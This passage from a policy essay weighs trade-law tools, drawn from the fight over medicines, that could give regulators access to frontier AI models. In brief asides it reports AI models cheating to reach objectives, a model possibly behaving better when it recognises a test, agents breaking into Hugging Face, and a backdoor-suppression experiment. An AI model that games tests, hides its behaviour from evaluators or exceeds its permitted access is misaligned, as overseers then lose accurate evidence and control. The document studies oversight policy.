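Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, thinks this cannot support a system of regulation. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims an auditor could verify. An accountant can certify figures in private because everyone agrees on how to count, but an AI evaluator has to make a judgment, which other experts can challenge only if they see the evidence. METR's account of the November assessment supports this. METR reported that much of the redacted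 evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain what to make of it.

Short of full publication, a public authority with a legal right to the unredacted file could have several evaluators read it independently and then compare their judgments. It could also decide which redactions were justified, as the European Medicines Agency does with drug trials. In METR's reviews, Anthropic made that decision, and METR could only report that Anthropic had made it.

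## Which tools from the medicines fight could protect regulators' access to AI?

METR saw Anthropic's unredacted evidence only because Anthropic agreed to show it. A government that wants a legal right to such access needs a domestic law that grants it and trade agreements that allow that law. Governments needed the same two things when they tried to protect public health under TRIPS. Six of the tools they used could plausibly be adapted to AI, though companies and their home governments would resist some much more than others.

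### A joint declaration on existing clauses

The Doha Declaration made narrow readings of TRIPS much harder to defend, even though it changed none of the agreement's articles. Countries that have accepted a source code clause could issue a similar declaration. CPTPP members, for example, could declare that "source code" means programs in a programming language, and does not include model weights, training data, test results or the interfaces evaluators use to query a model. USMCA members could add that examining one named model before its release counts as a "specific" examination, and that an evaluator working for a regulator counts as part of the regulatory body.

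Each agreement has a commission of member governments that can issue interpretations by consensus, without amending the treaty. The consensus rule gives the United States a veto in the USMCA. The CPTPP is more promising because the United States is not a member, and two countries that are, Britain and Japan, have accepted wider exceptions in other agreements. Jones and colleagues name the CPTPP's coming review as an occasion to renegotiate the clause.

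The main objection is that an interpretation cannot add what the text lacks. A declaration that claimed to find a right to read code in the CPTPP, for example, would in effect amend the treaty. The members could avoid this by declaring only what the clause covers. That would protect most of an examination and leave only the training code out of reach. It would also reduce the uncertainty that worries TACD, a forum of American and European consumer groups. TACD points out that manufacturers may use the clauses to resist laws requiring them to share repair software. Repair campaigners are therefore possible allies for AI regulators.

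### An exception with open grounds

Ministers at Doha also confirmed that each government may choose its own grounds for a compulsory licence, and governments later used a wider range of grounds. A similar rule for AI would let each country choose the public purposes for which its regulators may examine a system, instead of relying on the fixed list in the general exceptions.

The EU's agreement with New Zealand already has such a provision for privacy. Article 12.5(2) lets each side adopt the measures "it deems appropriate" to protect personal data, and adds that nothing in the agreement affects the protection those measures give. Jones and colleagues suggest a similar carve-out for the regulation of AI and other digital technologies. In that carve-out, the word "deems" would leave a panel little room to replace the government's judgment with its own.

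The EU has been less generous about AI. Kushe (2026), in *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance*, examines the text released in February. Its ban on requiring access to source code extends to products that contain software, such as medical devices and smart meters. Authorities may see code for an investigation, inspection, examination or court case, or to remedy a breach of competition law. Kushe reads these exceptions as giving India no standing power to test high-risk systems before they go on sale, although the EU has given its own authorities access under the AI Act. This may be too pessimistic, since "inspection" and "examination" could cover checks before sale, but India would have to win that argument. The EU's agreement with Singapore expressly allows such checks.

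Adding an open exception requires an amendment or a new agreement, so every party has to accept it, usually with its parliament's approval. Upcoming opportunities include the review that India and the EU must hold after five years of their agreement, and the digital economy agreement that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has been negotiating.

Companies would object that an open exception defeats the rule, because a government could demand code, pass it to a local rival and call the demand a safety measure. Drafters could address this by leaving the exception's purposes open but restricting what officials do with the information. Mahusin and Prilliadi (2025), in *Shaping Source Code Provision in DEFA*, a brief on the ASEAN talks, distinguish access from disclosure. With access, officials examine code on site, on a secure system or through escrow, in which a third party holds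 a copy. Disclosure spreads the code more widely or makes it public. Some ASEAN members already regulate access this way. Indonesia requires suppliers of custom software for public bodies to hand over the code or place it in escrow, and Malaysian investigators can compel access with a magistrate's warrant.

### Compulsory submission in confidence

Drug regulators receive trial data and manufacturing details for every new medicine because companies cannot sell it without submitting them. A similar rule for AI would require the developer of any model above a set size or level of ability to file a description of the model, its safety tests and its incident records before release. The developer would also have to let evaluators test the weights on the developer's own machines. Officials would have the same duty to protect this information as they have for drug data under Article 39.3.

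A national parliament can pass such a law without another government's consent. TRIPS does not limit what a regulator may demand, and the CPTPP and the USMCA probably allow a filing requirement that excludes source code. But a country with a deal like Indonesia's would need US consent or would risk losing the tariff rate in its deal.

The law has to define the disclosure duty carefully. Goyal and colleagues point out that California's law did not require OpenAI to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, because it defines a critical incident narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk. A drug company has to file its trial results whether or not anyone was harmed. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) suggests that a developer first disclose facts that rivals cannot easily exploit and users cannot easily game, such as where the data came from and what the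 system is meant to achieve. The regulator would ask for more only if those facts suggested a problem.

A regulator could also bargain over the form of access. Goyal and colleagues describe an "exchange rate" between access, queries and computing power. A developer that refuses to give access to its model's internals could offer more test runs instead. This may work for measuring bias, but not for catching a developer that tampers with the answers.

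Companies will object that government files leak, or that a court may order their release. Kilic describes a case in Seattle, where Lyft and Uber had agreed to give the city quarterly reports on their rides. An analyst requested the reports under the state's public records law to check whether the companies served communities of colour fairly, and Lyft argued that they were trade secrets. The state's supreme court held that they were still public records, and that the city could withhold them only if release was clearly against the public interest and would do serious, irreparable damage. The public probably gained from that ruling, but an AI company would cite it as a reason to submit nothing. A parliament can meet the objection by exempting what companies submit from public records requests, and by letting inspectors examine weights and code without removing them.

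### Promises not to complain

Clinton's 2000 executive order lifted the threat of unilateral US sanctions over HIV drugs in sub-Saharan Africa, and a moratorium kept non-violation complaints out of TRIPS until it lapsed in 2026. The United States or the EU could similarly promise not to use trade complaints, watch lists or tariffs against a country whose regulators examine AI systems in confidence. WTO members could also agree on a moratorium covering only non-violation complaints against laws that allow such examinations, which would require a smaller concession from the United States than restoring the old one.

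A unilateral promise needs only one government's agreement. An American president can make one without Congress, as Clinton did, but the present administration has been obtaining commitments on source code from its trading partners. The EU is more likely to make such a promise. Without reopening the agreement, it could tell India that it will not complain about pre-market checks like those in its own AI Act.

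A government can withdraw its promise whenever it likes, but George W. Bush kept Clinton's policy on medicines, and members renewed the moratorium for more than twenty years. Clinton's order left American officials to judge whether a law qualified. A promise on AI should instead set a test that outsiders can check, such as whether the law binds officials to secrecy and applies equally to local companies. Writing the promise into a trade agreement would make it harder to withdraw.

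### A sample clause

The illustrative clause below, which no government has proposed, could replace the exceptions in a digital trade agreement. It combines open grounds, a duty of confidentiality and a promise not to complain.

A trade agreement could, for example, state that nothing in it prevents a party from requiring access to software, including its source code, model weights, training data, test results and records, for any public purpose the party deems appropriate, before or after the software goes on sale. The party could require this access for a public authority or for an evaluator acting on its behalf. It could also require the owner to keep a fixed copy of each version the party examines, and its logs, for a reasonable period. In return, the party would have to apply the same rules to its own companies, protect the information against disclosure and commercial use, and take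 no copies where inspection on the owner's systems is enough. If a requirement met these three conditions, no party could bring a complaint or impose a trade measure against it, even if it took away a benefit that party expected.

The phrase "deems appropriate" in paragraph 1 comes from the EU's agreement with New Zealand. Paragraph 2 adapts Jones and colleagues' wording on who may carry out an assessment. Paragraph 4 addresses Kushe's point that developers keep retraining their models, so the version an authority wants to examine may no longer exist. Kushe also wants companies to preserve logs because, unlike code, they show what the system did rather than what the developer intended.

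Under paragraph 3, a government would not have to defend its reasons for inspecting, but it would have to show a panel that it treated companies equally and kept their secrets. Companies would rightly object that a secret leak is hard to prove. The requirement to inspect on the owner's systems is the best protection against leaks, because officials who hold no copy have less to pass on.

### A compulsory order for inspection only

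Compulsory licences let countries buy patented drugs at a fraction of the price, and sometimes just threatening to issue one led to a discount. An AI version would be much narrower. If a company refused a request for access, a regulator could order it to let a named evaluator examine the system. The evaluator could not copy the system or use it commercially, and the government would pay the company's costs.

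Published support for this idea is thin. Kilic reports proposals for compulsory licences, borrowed from patent law, and for a "trade secret fair use" defence modelled on copyright. A court applying that defence would consider the purpose of the use, its effect on the owner and whether a reasonable royalty would be appropriate. These proposals mainly concern people who want to use a secret, such as independent repairers. An inspection order takes less from the owner than letting others use the secret, so it should be easier to justify.

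A national legislature could create the power, and courts would supervise it. Judges already order something similar in individual disputes. American customs officials accused an importer of passing off Chinese pencils as Philippine ones. In 2023 an appeals court held that the importer had a right to see the confidential evidence against it, and that a protective order could stop the evidence from spreading further. In Idaho, a state agency cut disabled residents' care budgets and refused to explain its calculations, calling them trade secrets. A judge ordered the agency to reveal them, and they turned out to be formulas in an Excel spreadsheet that the agency had written itself and never properly validated. The American Civil Liberties Union, which brought the case, needed three experts, more than $40,000 and about 2,000 hours of legal work to win a settlement. Few people could pay for that,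 which is a reason to give the power to a public authority.

Delay is the main objection to a last-resort order. Natco got its licence fifteen months after first approaching Bayer, and an AI developer may replace a model several times in that time. If regulators could inspect only after a refusal and at public expense, companies would have a strong incentive to refuse. The order therefore makes sense only as a supplement to compulsory submission, for systems that a filing duty doesn't cover, such as models already on the market when the law took effect. Payment would normally cover the cost of hosting the evaluator but not the value of the secret, which the company keeps. But if the government had earlier promised secrecy, as in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, it might have to pay more.

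### Shared evaluators and the WHO model

WHO prequalification helps countries buy medicines that their own regulators lack the capacity to check. About 70% of countries have weak or inadequate systems for overseeing medicines and vaccines, according to WHO's *Prequalification of health products* (2026). The programme began in 1987 to support UNICEF's vaccine purchases and added medicines in 2001, starting with AIDS drugs. A manufacturer submits a file, which WHO's assessors review. Depending on the product, they also test samples and inspect the factory. WHO publicly lists the products that pass, publishes summaries of its reports and continues to monitor the listed products. By the end of 2025 it had listed more than 1,700 products.

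UN agencies and other large buyers use WHO's list to decide what to purchase, although WHO is not a regulator and its list does not make a product legal anywhere. The list supports billions of dollars of donor-funded orders a year, so manufacturers have a strong reason to apply.

A listed medicine still needs approval in each country, but WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for prequalified medicines and vaccines* describes how countries avoid repeating WHO's work. The manufacturer signs a consent form for each country and gives the national regulator the same file that WHO approved. WHO then shares its assessment and inspection findings on a secure website, open only to named officials who have signed confidentiality undertakings. The regulator promises a decision within 90 days and remains free to refuse approval. Rethink Priorities' *An overview of WHO Prequalification* puts the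 median time to a decision at 90 days, compared with at least two years by the usual route.

Under a parallel procedure, national regulators can also rely on the findings of regulators that WHO recognises for their high standards. WHO used to call these "stringent" authorities, and is replacing that category with a list based on evaluations of their performance.

Prequalification is useful but limited. It covers only about a tenth of the products on WHO's list of essential medicines. Rethink Priorities estimates its budget at $30–40 million a year, with about half coming from Unitaid, a fifth from the Gates Foundation and the rest from manufacturers' fees. Rethink Priorities could not tell whether the fees deter applicants. Santos and Fletcher (2022), in *Despite Reforms, WHO 'Prequalification' Program for Vital Medicines and Diagnostics Is Inconsistent*, found that reforms had sped up the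 process but many delays remained.

In an AI version, several governments would appoint joint evaluators to examine a model once and share the full report with each participating regulator on similar terms. Each regulator would then make its own decision. The closest existing arrangement is a network of ten members, including Kenya, Singapore, Britain, the EU and the United States. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) reports that the network has jointly tested AI agents for fraud, cybersecurity problems and leaks of sensitive information. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first shared guidance, completed around a meeting in Seoul, on choosing tests, making results comparable and keeping records. So far the members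 share methods, and they would need a further agreement to exchange confidential findings about particular companies.

Governments could set this up through arrangements between their institutes, without changing any trade agreement. At first they would also need the developers' consent, unless one of the governments already had a legal right to the information. The EU has such a right, and the AI Act allows confidentiality arrangements through which a smaller country could benefit from it.

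A regulator that relies on someone else's report needs to know how thorough the work was. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches current best practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. The paper also proposes accreditation for auditors and a non-profit body to supervise them.

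Developers might object that a shared report would soon be out of date, because they can change a model overnight, whereas a tablet's composition stays the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse when those conditions change. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review. Prequalification also depends on large buyers, and finding an equivalent for AI would be harder. Governments could partly fill that role by buying only AI systems that have a shared report, a condition most source code clauses permit.

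### Deleting, redrafting or avoiding the clause

Jones and colleagues would rather drop the source code clause. They propose rewriting the trade secrets articles that many agreements already contain, so that these cover only dishonest commercial conduct and expressly exclude regulation. A company could then sue in the country's courts, whereas only a government can invoke a source code clause. Jones and colleagues concede that this depends on how well those courts protect secrets, which is what companies doubt.

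They argued for deleting the clause partly because the governments that had forced companies to hand over code had not signed agreements containing it. That is less true now that India, which Jones had listed among those governments, has agreed to such clauses with both Britain and the EU. Deletion still has precedents. New Zealand has stopped negotiating such clauses, and Mahusin and Prilliadi list several recent agreements without a binding one, including the upgraded agreement between ASEAN, Australia and New Zealand. EDRi (2025), a European network of digital rights groups, still considers the clauses barriers to software oversight, despite their exceptions.

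If governments keep the clause, Jones and colleagues want a narrow definition of source code, room for assessments by workers, consumers and researchers, and confirmation that the exceptions in domestic intellectual property law still apply. Mahusin and Prilliadi also keep the ban on forced disclosure and add access before and after release. But a detailed list of exceptions can become outdated. Kilic, one of Jones's co-authors, thinks the USMCA's exceptions were outdated by 2024. A broad carve-out avoids this problem, which is a good reason to prefer it to a longer list.

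Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose avoiding the dispute over access by requiring any company that releases a frontier model to publish a small "analog" model within one to three months. The company would train the analog on the same data and then teach it to imitate the larger model, a process called distillation. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% of the larger model's parameters. The researchers estimate that one with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759 to make and publish.

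Their case rests on evidence that safety methods carry over from small models to larger ones. In one experiment, researchers planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, and found an adjustment to the model's internal state that suppressed it. They converted the adjustment for models with up to 3 billion parameters, and it cut the trigger's success rate from nearly 100% to below 5%. The leading models are far larger. Even when a fix transfers, a regulator also learns little about whether the large model is dangerous, because the small one may lack the dangerous ability.

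Upadhyay and colleagues compare their proposal to American rules on generic drugs, but a generic contains the same active substance as the original, while an analog is deliberately weaker. Analogs would help independent researchers develop safety methods but could not replace an inspection. A source code clause could also obstruct the proposal, which asks for training scripts, though it accepts equivalent documentation.

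### How poorer countries could use the precedents

*Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) argues that countries of the global South can influence AI rules even if they do not build the leading models. It cites the Doha Declaration and the Paris climate agreement, in which India and others secured lighter duties for developing countries. It credits the success at Doha to a simple argument that public health matters more than intellectual property. The same kind of argument could work against regulators, because governments that accept that advanced AI is essential to development may support weak rules to attract it.

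These countries would benefit most from the precedents by acting together before they sign. ASEAN members could agree on one exception for their digital agreement and then ask for it in talks with non-members. A brief for T20 Brasil, the think-tank forum of Brazil's G20 presidency, suggests that the G20 could build support for renegotiating source code rules. It predicts that technology companies will threaten to leave countries that demand data, but notes that Uber agreed to share trip data with the government of Lagos after first refusing.

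A country also needs a law in place for its trade negotiators to defend. Kilic thinks governments should write public interest exceptions into national law and have their negotiators follow them. Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, describes Canada as entering USMCA talks "with nothing binding to defend". A government that has already passed an inspection law can ask for an exception that fits that law, and its trading partners have to say openly which part of it they want the government to give up.

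### Ranking the tools

The table puts the tools in order of overall promise, giving more weight to the evidence than to ease of adoption.

| Tool | Evidence from medicines | Ease of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory submission in confidence | Strong: regulators receive data on every new drug | Fairly easy: one parliament can act, unless a tariff deal forbids it |
| Shared evaluators | Strong on saving time, but dependent on large buyers | Easy to start, because a network exists and no treaty has to change |
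| Exception with open grounds | Moderate: governments used the freedom, but outside pressure deterred many | Hard in existing agreements, easier in new ones |
| Joint declaration | Moderate: it strengthened governments' arguments, but later deals weakened its effect | Hard: every member has to agree |
| Promise not to complain | Mixed: it removed real threats, but the moratorium lapsed | Legally easy, but unlikely from Washington at present |
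| Order for inspection only | Weak: licences worked for pills and have almost no record for secrets | Possible under national law, but slow to use |

What a country should do first depends on what it has already signed. A CPTPP member can already require developers to submit test results and allow tests on their weights, and it can seek a declaration to remove any doubt. A country still negotiating should ask for the open exception now, because it will be much harder to obtain later. Indonesia has the fewest choices, since its deal with the United States protects "other proprietary knowledge" as well as code. Shared evaluators would suit it best, because if American developers agreed to let a joint team examine their models, Indonesian officials could read the team's report without requiring anything from the companies.

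## Where does the comparison between medicines and AI break down?

Governments that borrow tools from the medicines fight would be applying them to a different kind of product in a different political climate. Some of these differences weaken the case for regulator access, while others only change how regulators should pursue it or how much trade law is likely to help.

### Copies and attackers

When Cipla copied three AIDS drugs, the patent owners lost sales and patients lived longer, so the AIDS campaign could argue that more copies meant fewer deaths. Nobody can make that argument for a powerful model's leaked weights, because copying them is more dangerous. An article on Just Security, an American law and security site, explains that an adversary who holds the weights can run the model without restrictions, modify it for malicious purposes or study it to build a rival.

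Test results can be dangerous too. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not disclose their methods, the exact dates of discovery or the affected algorithms.

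Anthropic had been more open in July, when it published new attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that neither attack affected any system in use. But the December findings concerned cryptography that people rely on every day.

An AI regulator's files would include wording that gets a model to help with a cyberattack. The European Medicines Agency can publish a report showing that a painkiller causes heart attacks, because the news helps patients and hurts only the manufacturer. But publishing a list of ways around a model's safeguards would help attackers first. The EU's practice of publishing drug data is therefore a poor precedent for the most sensitive AI records, though it still suits summaries of training data or evidence of bias.

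Confidential inspection is easier to carry over from medicines to AI. The National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks and protects codes for the United States, briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on the discovery. The centre's chief technical officer confirmed that it was new and valid and said that it posed no immediate threat, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). The public got a second opinion while the method stayed secret. However, outside cryptographers could not check this assessment, and the companies had chosen what to report.

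Secrecy also caused confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of seemingly mixed messages in which the NSA called for encryption upgrades to speed up immediately and, on the same day, joined other agencies in denying any "immediate and widespread threat". Cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was, and Bitcoin plunged.

Because leaks are dangerous, regulators should test weights on the developer's machines, keep no copies and publish conclusions without the methods. The case for letting dozens of countries examine the same weights separately is also weaker, since each new group of inspectors could cause a leak. But some of this secrecy can be temporary. Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that labs outside the US also do research, so others may find the same weaknesses. Both companies plan to move their systems to safer cryptography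 in the first half of 2027. A regulator could require publication once users have had time to switch.

### What the maker does not know

A chemist can learn from Merck's patent on efavirenz what the drug is and how to make it, but an AI company can read every file it has on a new model and still not know what the model can do. Anthropic and OpenAI gave this uncertainty as a reason for testing their models' cryptographic capabilities before release. Documents were not enough for copying mRNA vaccines either, but the original manufacturers' engineers had the missing knowledge and could have taught it.

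Drug regulators judge products that nobody fully understands. Doctors used aspirin for about seventy years before anyone showed how it worked. A clinical trial measures what a drug does to patients, and a regulator can act on the result without knowing the mechanism. Opponents of inspecting AI could argue that officials will learn little from a system its own developer does not understand, but that objection would also apply to such drugs. They could also argue that an official pass would give the public false comfort, which is a real risk.

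Tests of an AI model's behaviour can serve the same purpose, but less reliably, because a model, unlike a pill, may recognise a test and behave better during it. Testing still finds faults that paperwork would not reveal. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) mentions research by Britain's AI Security Institute in which every model tested sometimes cheated to achieve an objective.

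The developer's ignorance strengthens the case for access, but it also makes a filing requirement modelled on drug approval insufficient. A drug company submits the results of trials it has already run. An AI regulator also needs the power to run tests the developer has not thought of or preferred not to run. When a model passes, the regulator should report that those particular tests found no problems, not that the model is safe.

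### A product that keeps changing

An approved tablet keeps the same composition, but an AI model can change within months. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) dates the first limited release of Anthropic's Mythos model to April 2026. Anthropic had Mythos 5 by June and Mythos 5.1 by late September. An inspection that took as long as Natco's application for a licence to make sorafenib would not have finished in time for any of them.

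Other people can change a model too. A developer who downloads an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can obtain, can fine-tune it by training it further, while nobody can turn a tablet of efavirenz into a different drug at home. Abungu and colleagues think that developers in countries such as India and Singapore could make a model more dangerous by fine-tuning it. They propose that anyone who fine-tunes one of the most advanced models should have to assess the risks and report problems to a government agency, with lighter duties at first for small developers. Kenya's cybercrime law already has a similar reporting duty. Abungu and colleagues concede that the plan needs well-resourced agencies, which most developing countries lack.

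Even rich countries are still building this capacity. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Germany is creating an AI security institute inspired by Britain's to assess what frontier models can do and advise the government on the risks. A regulator that tests models on the developer's machines doesn't have to buy the computing power, but the developer can tamper with the results more easily.

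AI models change constantly, so regulators can't rely on a single approval before release. They need access for as long as a model is in use, with a new check after any substantial change. Evaluating models is also expensive, which makes shared evaluators more important for AI than for medicines. A poor country's drug regulator can test a tablet in an ordinary laboratory, but few governments could examine a frontier model alone.

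### Who would campaign for access?

The AIDS campaign had patients who could testify, prices that anyone could compare, and manufacturers that stood to sell more if it won. AI has no close equivalent to any of these.

When a faulty hiring program rejects someone, that person usually never finds out about the fault, and a catastrophe that an inspection prevents has no victims to bring before a judge. Incidents do attract attention, as the break-in at Hugging Face did in Congress, but the victim there was another AI company, which draws less sympathy than a dying patient.

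Success would also be hard to measure. AIDS campaigners could point to the falling price of a year's treatment, but there is no comparable figure to publish when a regulator finds a fault in a model and the developer quietly fixes it.

Chinese developers of open-weight models are the closest equivalent to a generic drug industry. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, argues that each unpredictable interruption in access to American models pushes companies and governments towards Chinese ones, which are cheaper and nearly as capable. Chatham House cites an estimate by the venture capital firm a16z that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. A country that can switch suppliers can bargain better with an American developer, as Brazil could with drug companies when it was able to buy Indian drugs. But Cipla gained directly from the campaign,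 because it could sell in countries with patents only if governments allowed it. A Chinese developer gains nothing when a regulator inspects OpenAI, and an even-handed law would subject the Chinese developer to inspection too.

Smaller American developers have a clearer interest in openness, at least about the rules. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that groups from the left and right want the White House to publish its framework for reviewing new models, which it had shown mostly to the big companies and not to open-source developers. Publishing the framework would tell everyone what developers have to show the government, but it would not give the public or other governments any right to see that material.

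The large AI companies themselves could be allies on one point. Non-violation complaints threaten the copyright exceptions they rely on to train their models. Kilic (2026) recounts in *The Moratorium the AI Industry Cannot Afford to Lose* that American technology companies were becoming aware of this danger in 2017, when WTO members renewed the moratorium on these complaints. A new moratorium would also protect inspection laws. However, the old one lapsed in 2026 despite the companies' interest, so either they did not press hard or the US government did not listen.

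Developing countries may also be harder to unite than they were before Doha. More medicine was good for their patients, and they could demand it without giving anything up. With AI, their desire to adopt the technology competes with their desire to control it. Abungu and colleagues describe a report, written with the University of Pretoria, that urges African governments to adopt AI. It cites a forecast that AI will double economic growth in countries like the United States and China by 2035. Abungu and colleagues recommend including developing countries in talks on AI rules from the start, because countries that have to fight for a voice will distrust the result.

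The missing coalition makes another Doha Declaration unlikely, though it does not weaken the reasons for access. Measures that one parliament or a few agencies can adopt have better prospects. Drug regulators gained their powers without a campaign like the one over AIDS. Congress first required companies to submit evidence that new drugs were safe in 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed about a hundred Americans. An AI disaster might produce a similar law, but governments would do better to prepare one beforehand.

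### Washington wants access for itself

In 2001 the US government and American drug companies both opposed compulsory licences abroad, while Washington kept its own power to override patents. Washington still treats itself differently from other governments. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes a policy of seeking "unfettered access" to AI for the US government's own use while restricting other countries' access to the most advanced models. The tariff deals restrict what partners may ask companies to show, but the June export controls restricted what a company could offer.

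The June order required Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two models. Graylin and Rosenwasser call this the first use of American export controls on an AI model rather than chips. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. According to Chatham House, Anthropic had just offered the EU access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost that access within days.

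Britain had a similar experience in September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the AI Security Institute until the United States had reviewed them. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) gives the reason as "because they're American companies". Anthropic then limited the institute's access to Mythos 5.1, according to *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant that draws on Politico and The Telegraph. By mid-October, the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

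A government that wants to test an AI model may therefore face opposition from the US government even if the developer is willing. An exception in a trade agreement does not help, because it protects the country demanding access but does not oblige the United States to allow the model's export. Importers of medicines have met this obstacle too. Rwanda could buy Apotex's tablets only because Canada had licensed their export. Regulators outside the United States will need agreements with the US government as well as their own laws, which weakens tools that rely on treaty wording alone.

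Washington's own behaviour nevertheless helps its critics. The United States found it harder to object to compulsory licences after threatening one over Cipro. It will find it similarly hard to argue that showing a model to a government destroys its commercial value when American officials insist on seeing models first. Those officials can answer that a company's secrets are safer with its own government than with a foreign one, or that security justifies the difference. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that decisions about who may use advanced models are quietly moving out of open politics and into national security. That would make campaigning much harder, because AIDS campaigners could read the disputed sections of South Africa's Medicines Act, whereas an unpublished framework gives campaigners no text to examine.

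### Might a state misuse what it learns?

Drug companies usually fear that officials will pass their files to a local manufacturer, which Article 39.3 forbids. A government that examines an AI model can also use what it learns for its own purposes. Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic engineers help the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. In June the administration told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. AI companies therefore have reason to fear that a government given access for safety tests will use it for spying or war.

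An intelligence agency may also prefer to keep a weakness for its own use. Anthropic and OpenAI continued their testing despite an earlier request to stop expanding their research on encryption, according to The Brussels Times' *Leading AI companies identify weaknesses in internet safety* (2026). If the request came from the government, the motive may have been a sensible fear of leaks. The NSA has urged a faster move to new cryptography, which protects the public and makes the old weaknesses less useful to spies. But people outside the government cannot tell whether it always chooses to protect the public over keeping a weakness for spying.

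China's rules show another kind of misuse. According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, China's registration and safety reviews for AI services began as a light requirement after release, but regulators later withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's ideology, and the process became a licensing system. This history is a fair objection to an exception that lets each government choose its own grounds for inspection, because "any public purpose" would include political control. The institute goes too far in using it to warn against regulation in general, since drug approval in democracies has not turned into censorship.

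This is a reason to change the terms of access. The sample clause forbids disclosure and commercial use, and it should also forbid officials to use what they learn for surveillance, military operations or policing opinion. The evaluators should work for a body separate from the intelligence services, which would be difficult where those services already employ the most useful experts on cyberattacks. Such limits would mean little in a state without independent courts, and the case for deep access is much weaker there. A trade exception would only stop other governments from bringing a trade complaint about the inspection, and would not force developers to operate in such a country.

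### A weaker WTO

The Doha Declaration was valuable partly because governments expected panels to interpret TRIPS in light of it. That expectation is weaker now. At a WTO meeting on 24 November 2026, a group of 132 members, represented by Colombia, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies on the Appellate Body, and the United States again refused. WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) summarises the American view that the Appellate Body had exceeded its powers by creating new rights and obligations.

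The same meeting considered a dispute that shows how enforcement has changed. The United States once took its objection to Brazil's patent law to the WTO. In July 2026 it instead imposed a 25% tariff on many Brazilian goods under Section 301, after an investigation that covered digital trade and intellectual property, among other subjects (Ward (2026), *US finalizes tariff hike on Brazilian imports, exempts notable products*). The United States had sold Brazil more goods than it bought for years (Price (2026), *US imposing a 25% tariff on some Brazilian imports starting July 22*), so a trade deficit cannot explain the measure.

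Brazil has now asked for a WTO panel to rule on that tariff and on another of 12.5%. The United States objected, which under WTO rules can delay a panel but not prevent one. If Brazil wins, the United States can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members and so cannot hear the case. A better-worded exception for AI regulators would not protect a country from a tariff imposed in this way.

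Governments that want binding rulings can use an interim arrangement for hearing appeals by arbitration, which partly replaces the WTO's Appellate Body. It has 62 WTO members with 60.4% of world trade, according to the Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). They include the EU, Britain, China, Japan, Canada and Brazil, but not the United States. The arrangement covers only WTO disputes. Most source code clauses are in regional agreements with their own panels, which do not depend on the Appellate Body, so a declaration on the meaning of "source code" would still be useful among CPTPP members.

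The WTO's weakening reduces the value of legal tools mainly in disputes with the United States. Even in the medicines fight, those tools worked slowly and under political pressure. South Africa's dispute with Washington never reached a panel, and Washington dropped its threat when protests made it politically damaging for an American candidate. Britain's AI Security Institute likewise regained its early access to American models without winning a case. Most countries have less influence in Washington than Britain, so they would have a better chance if they objected together.
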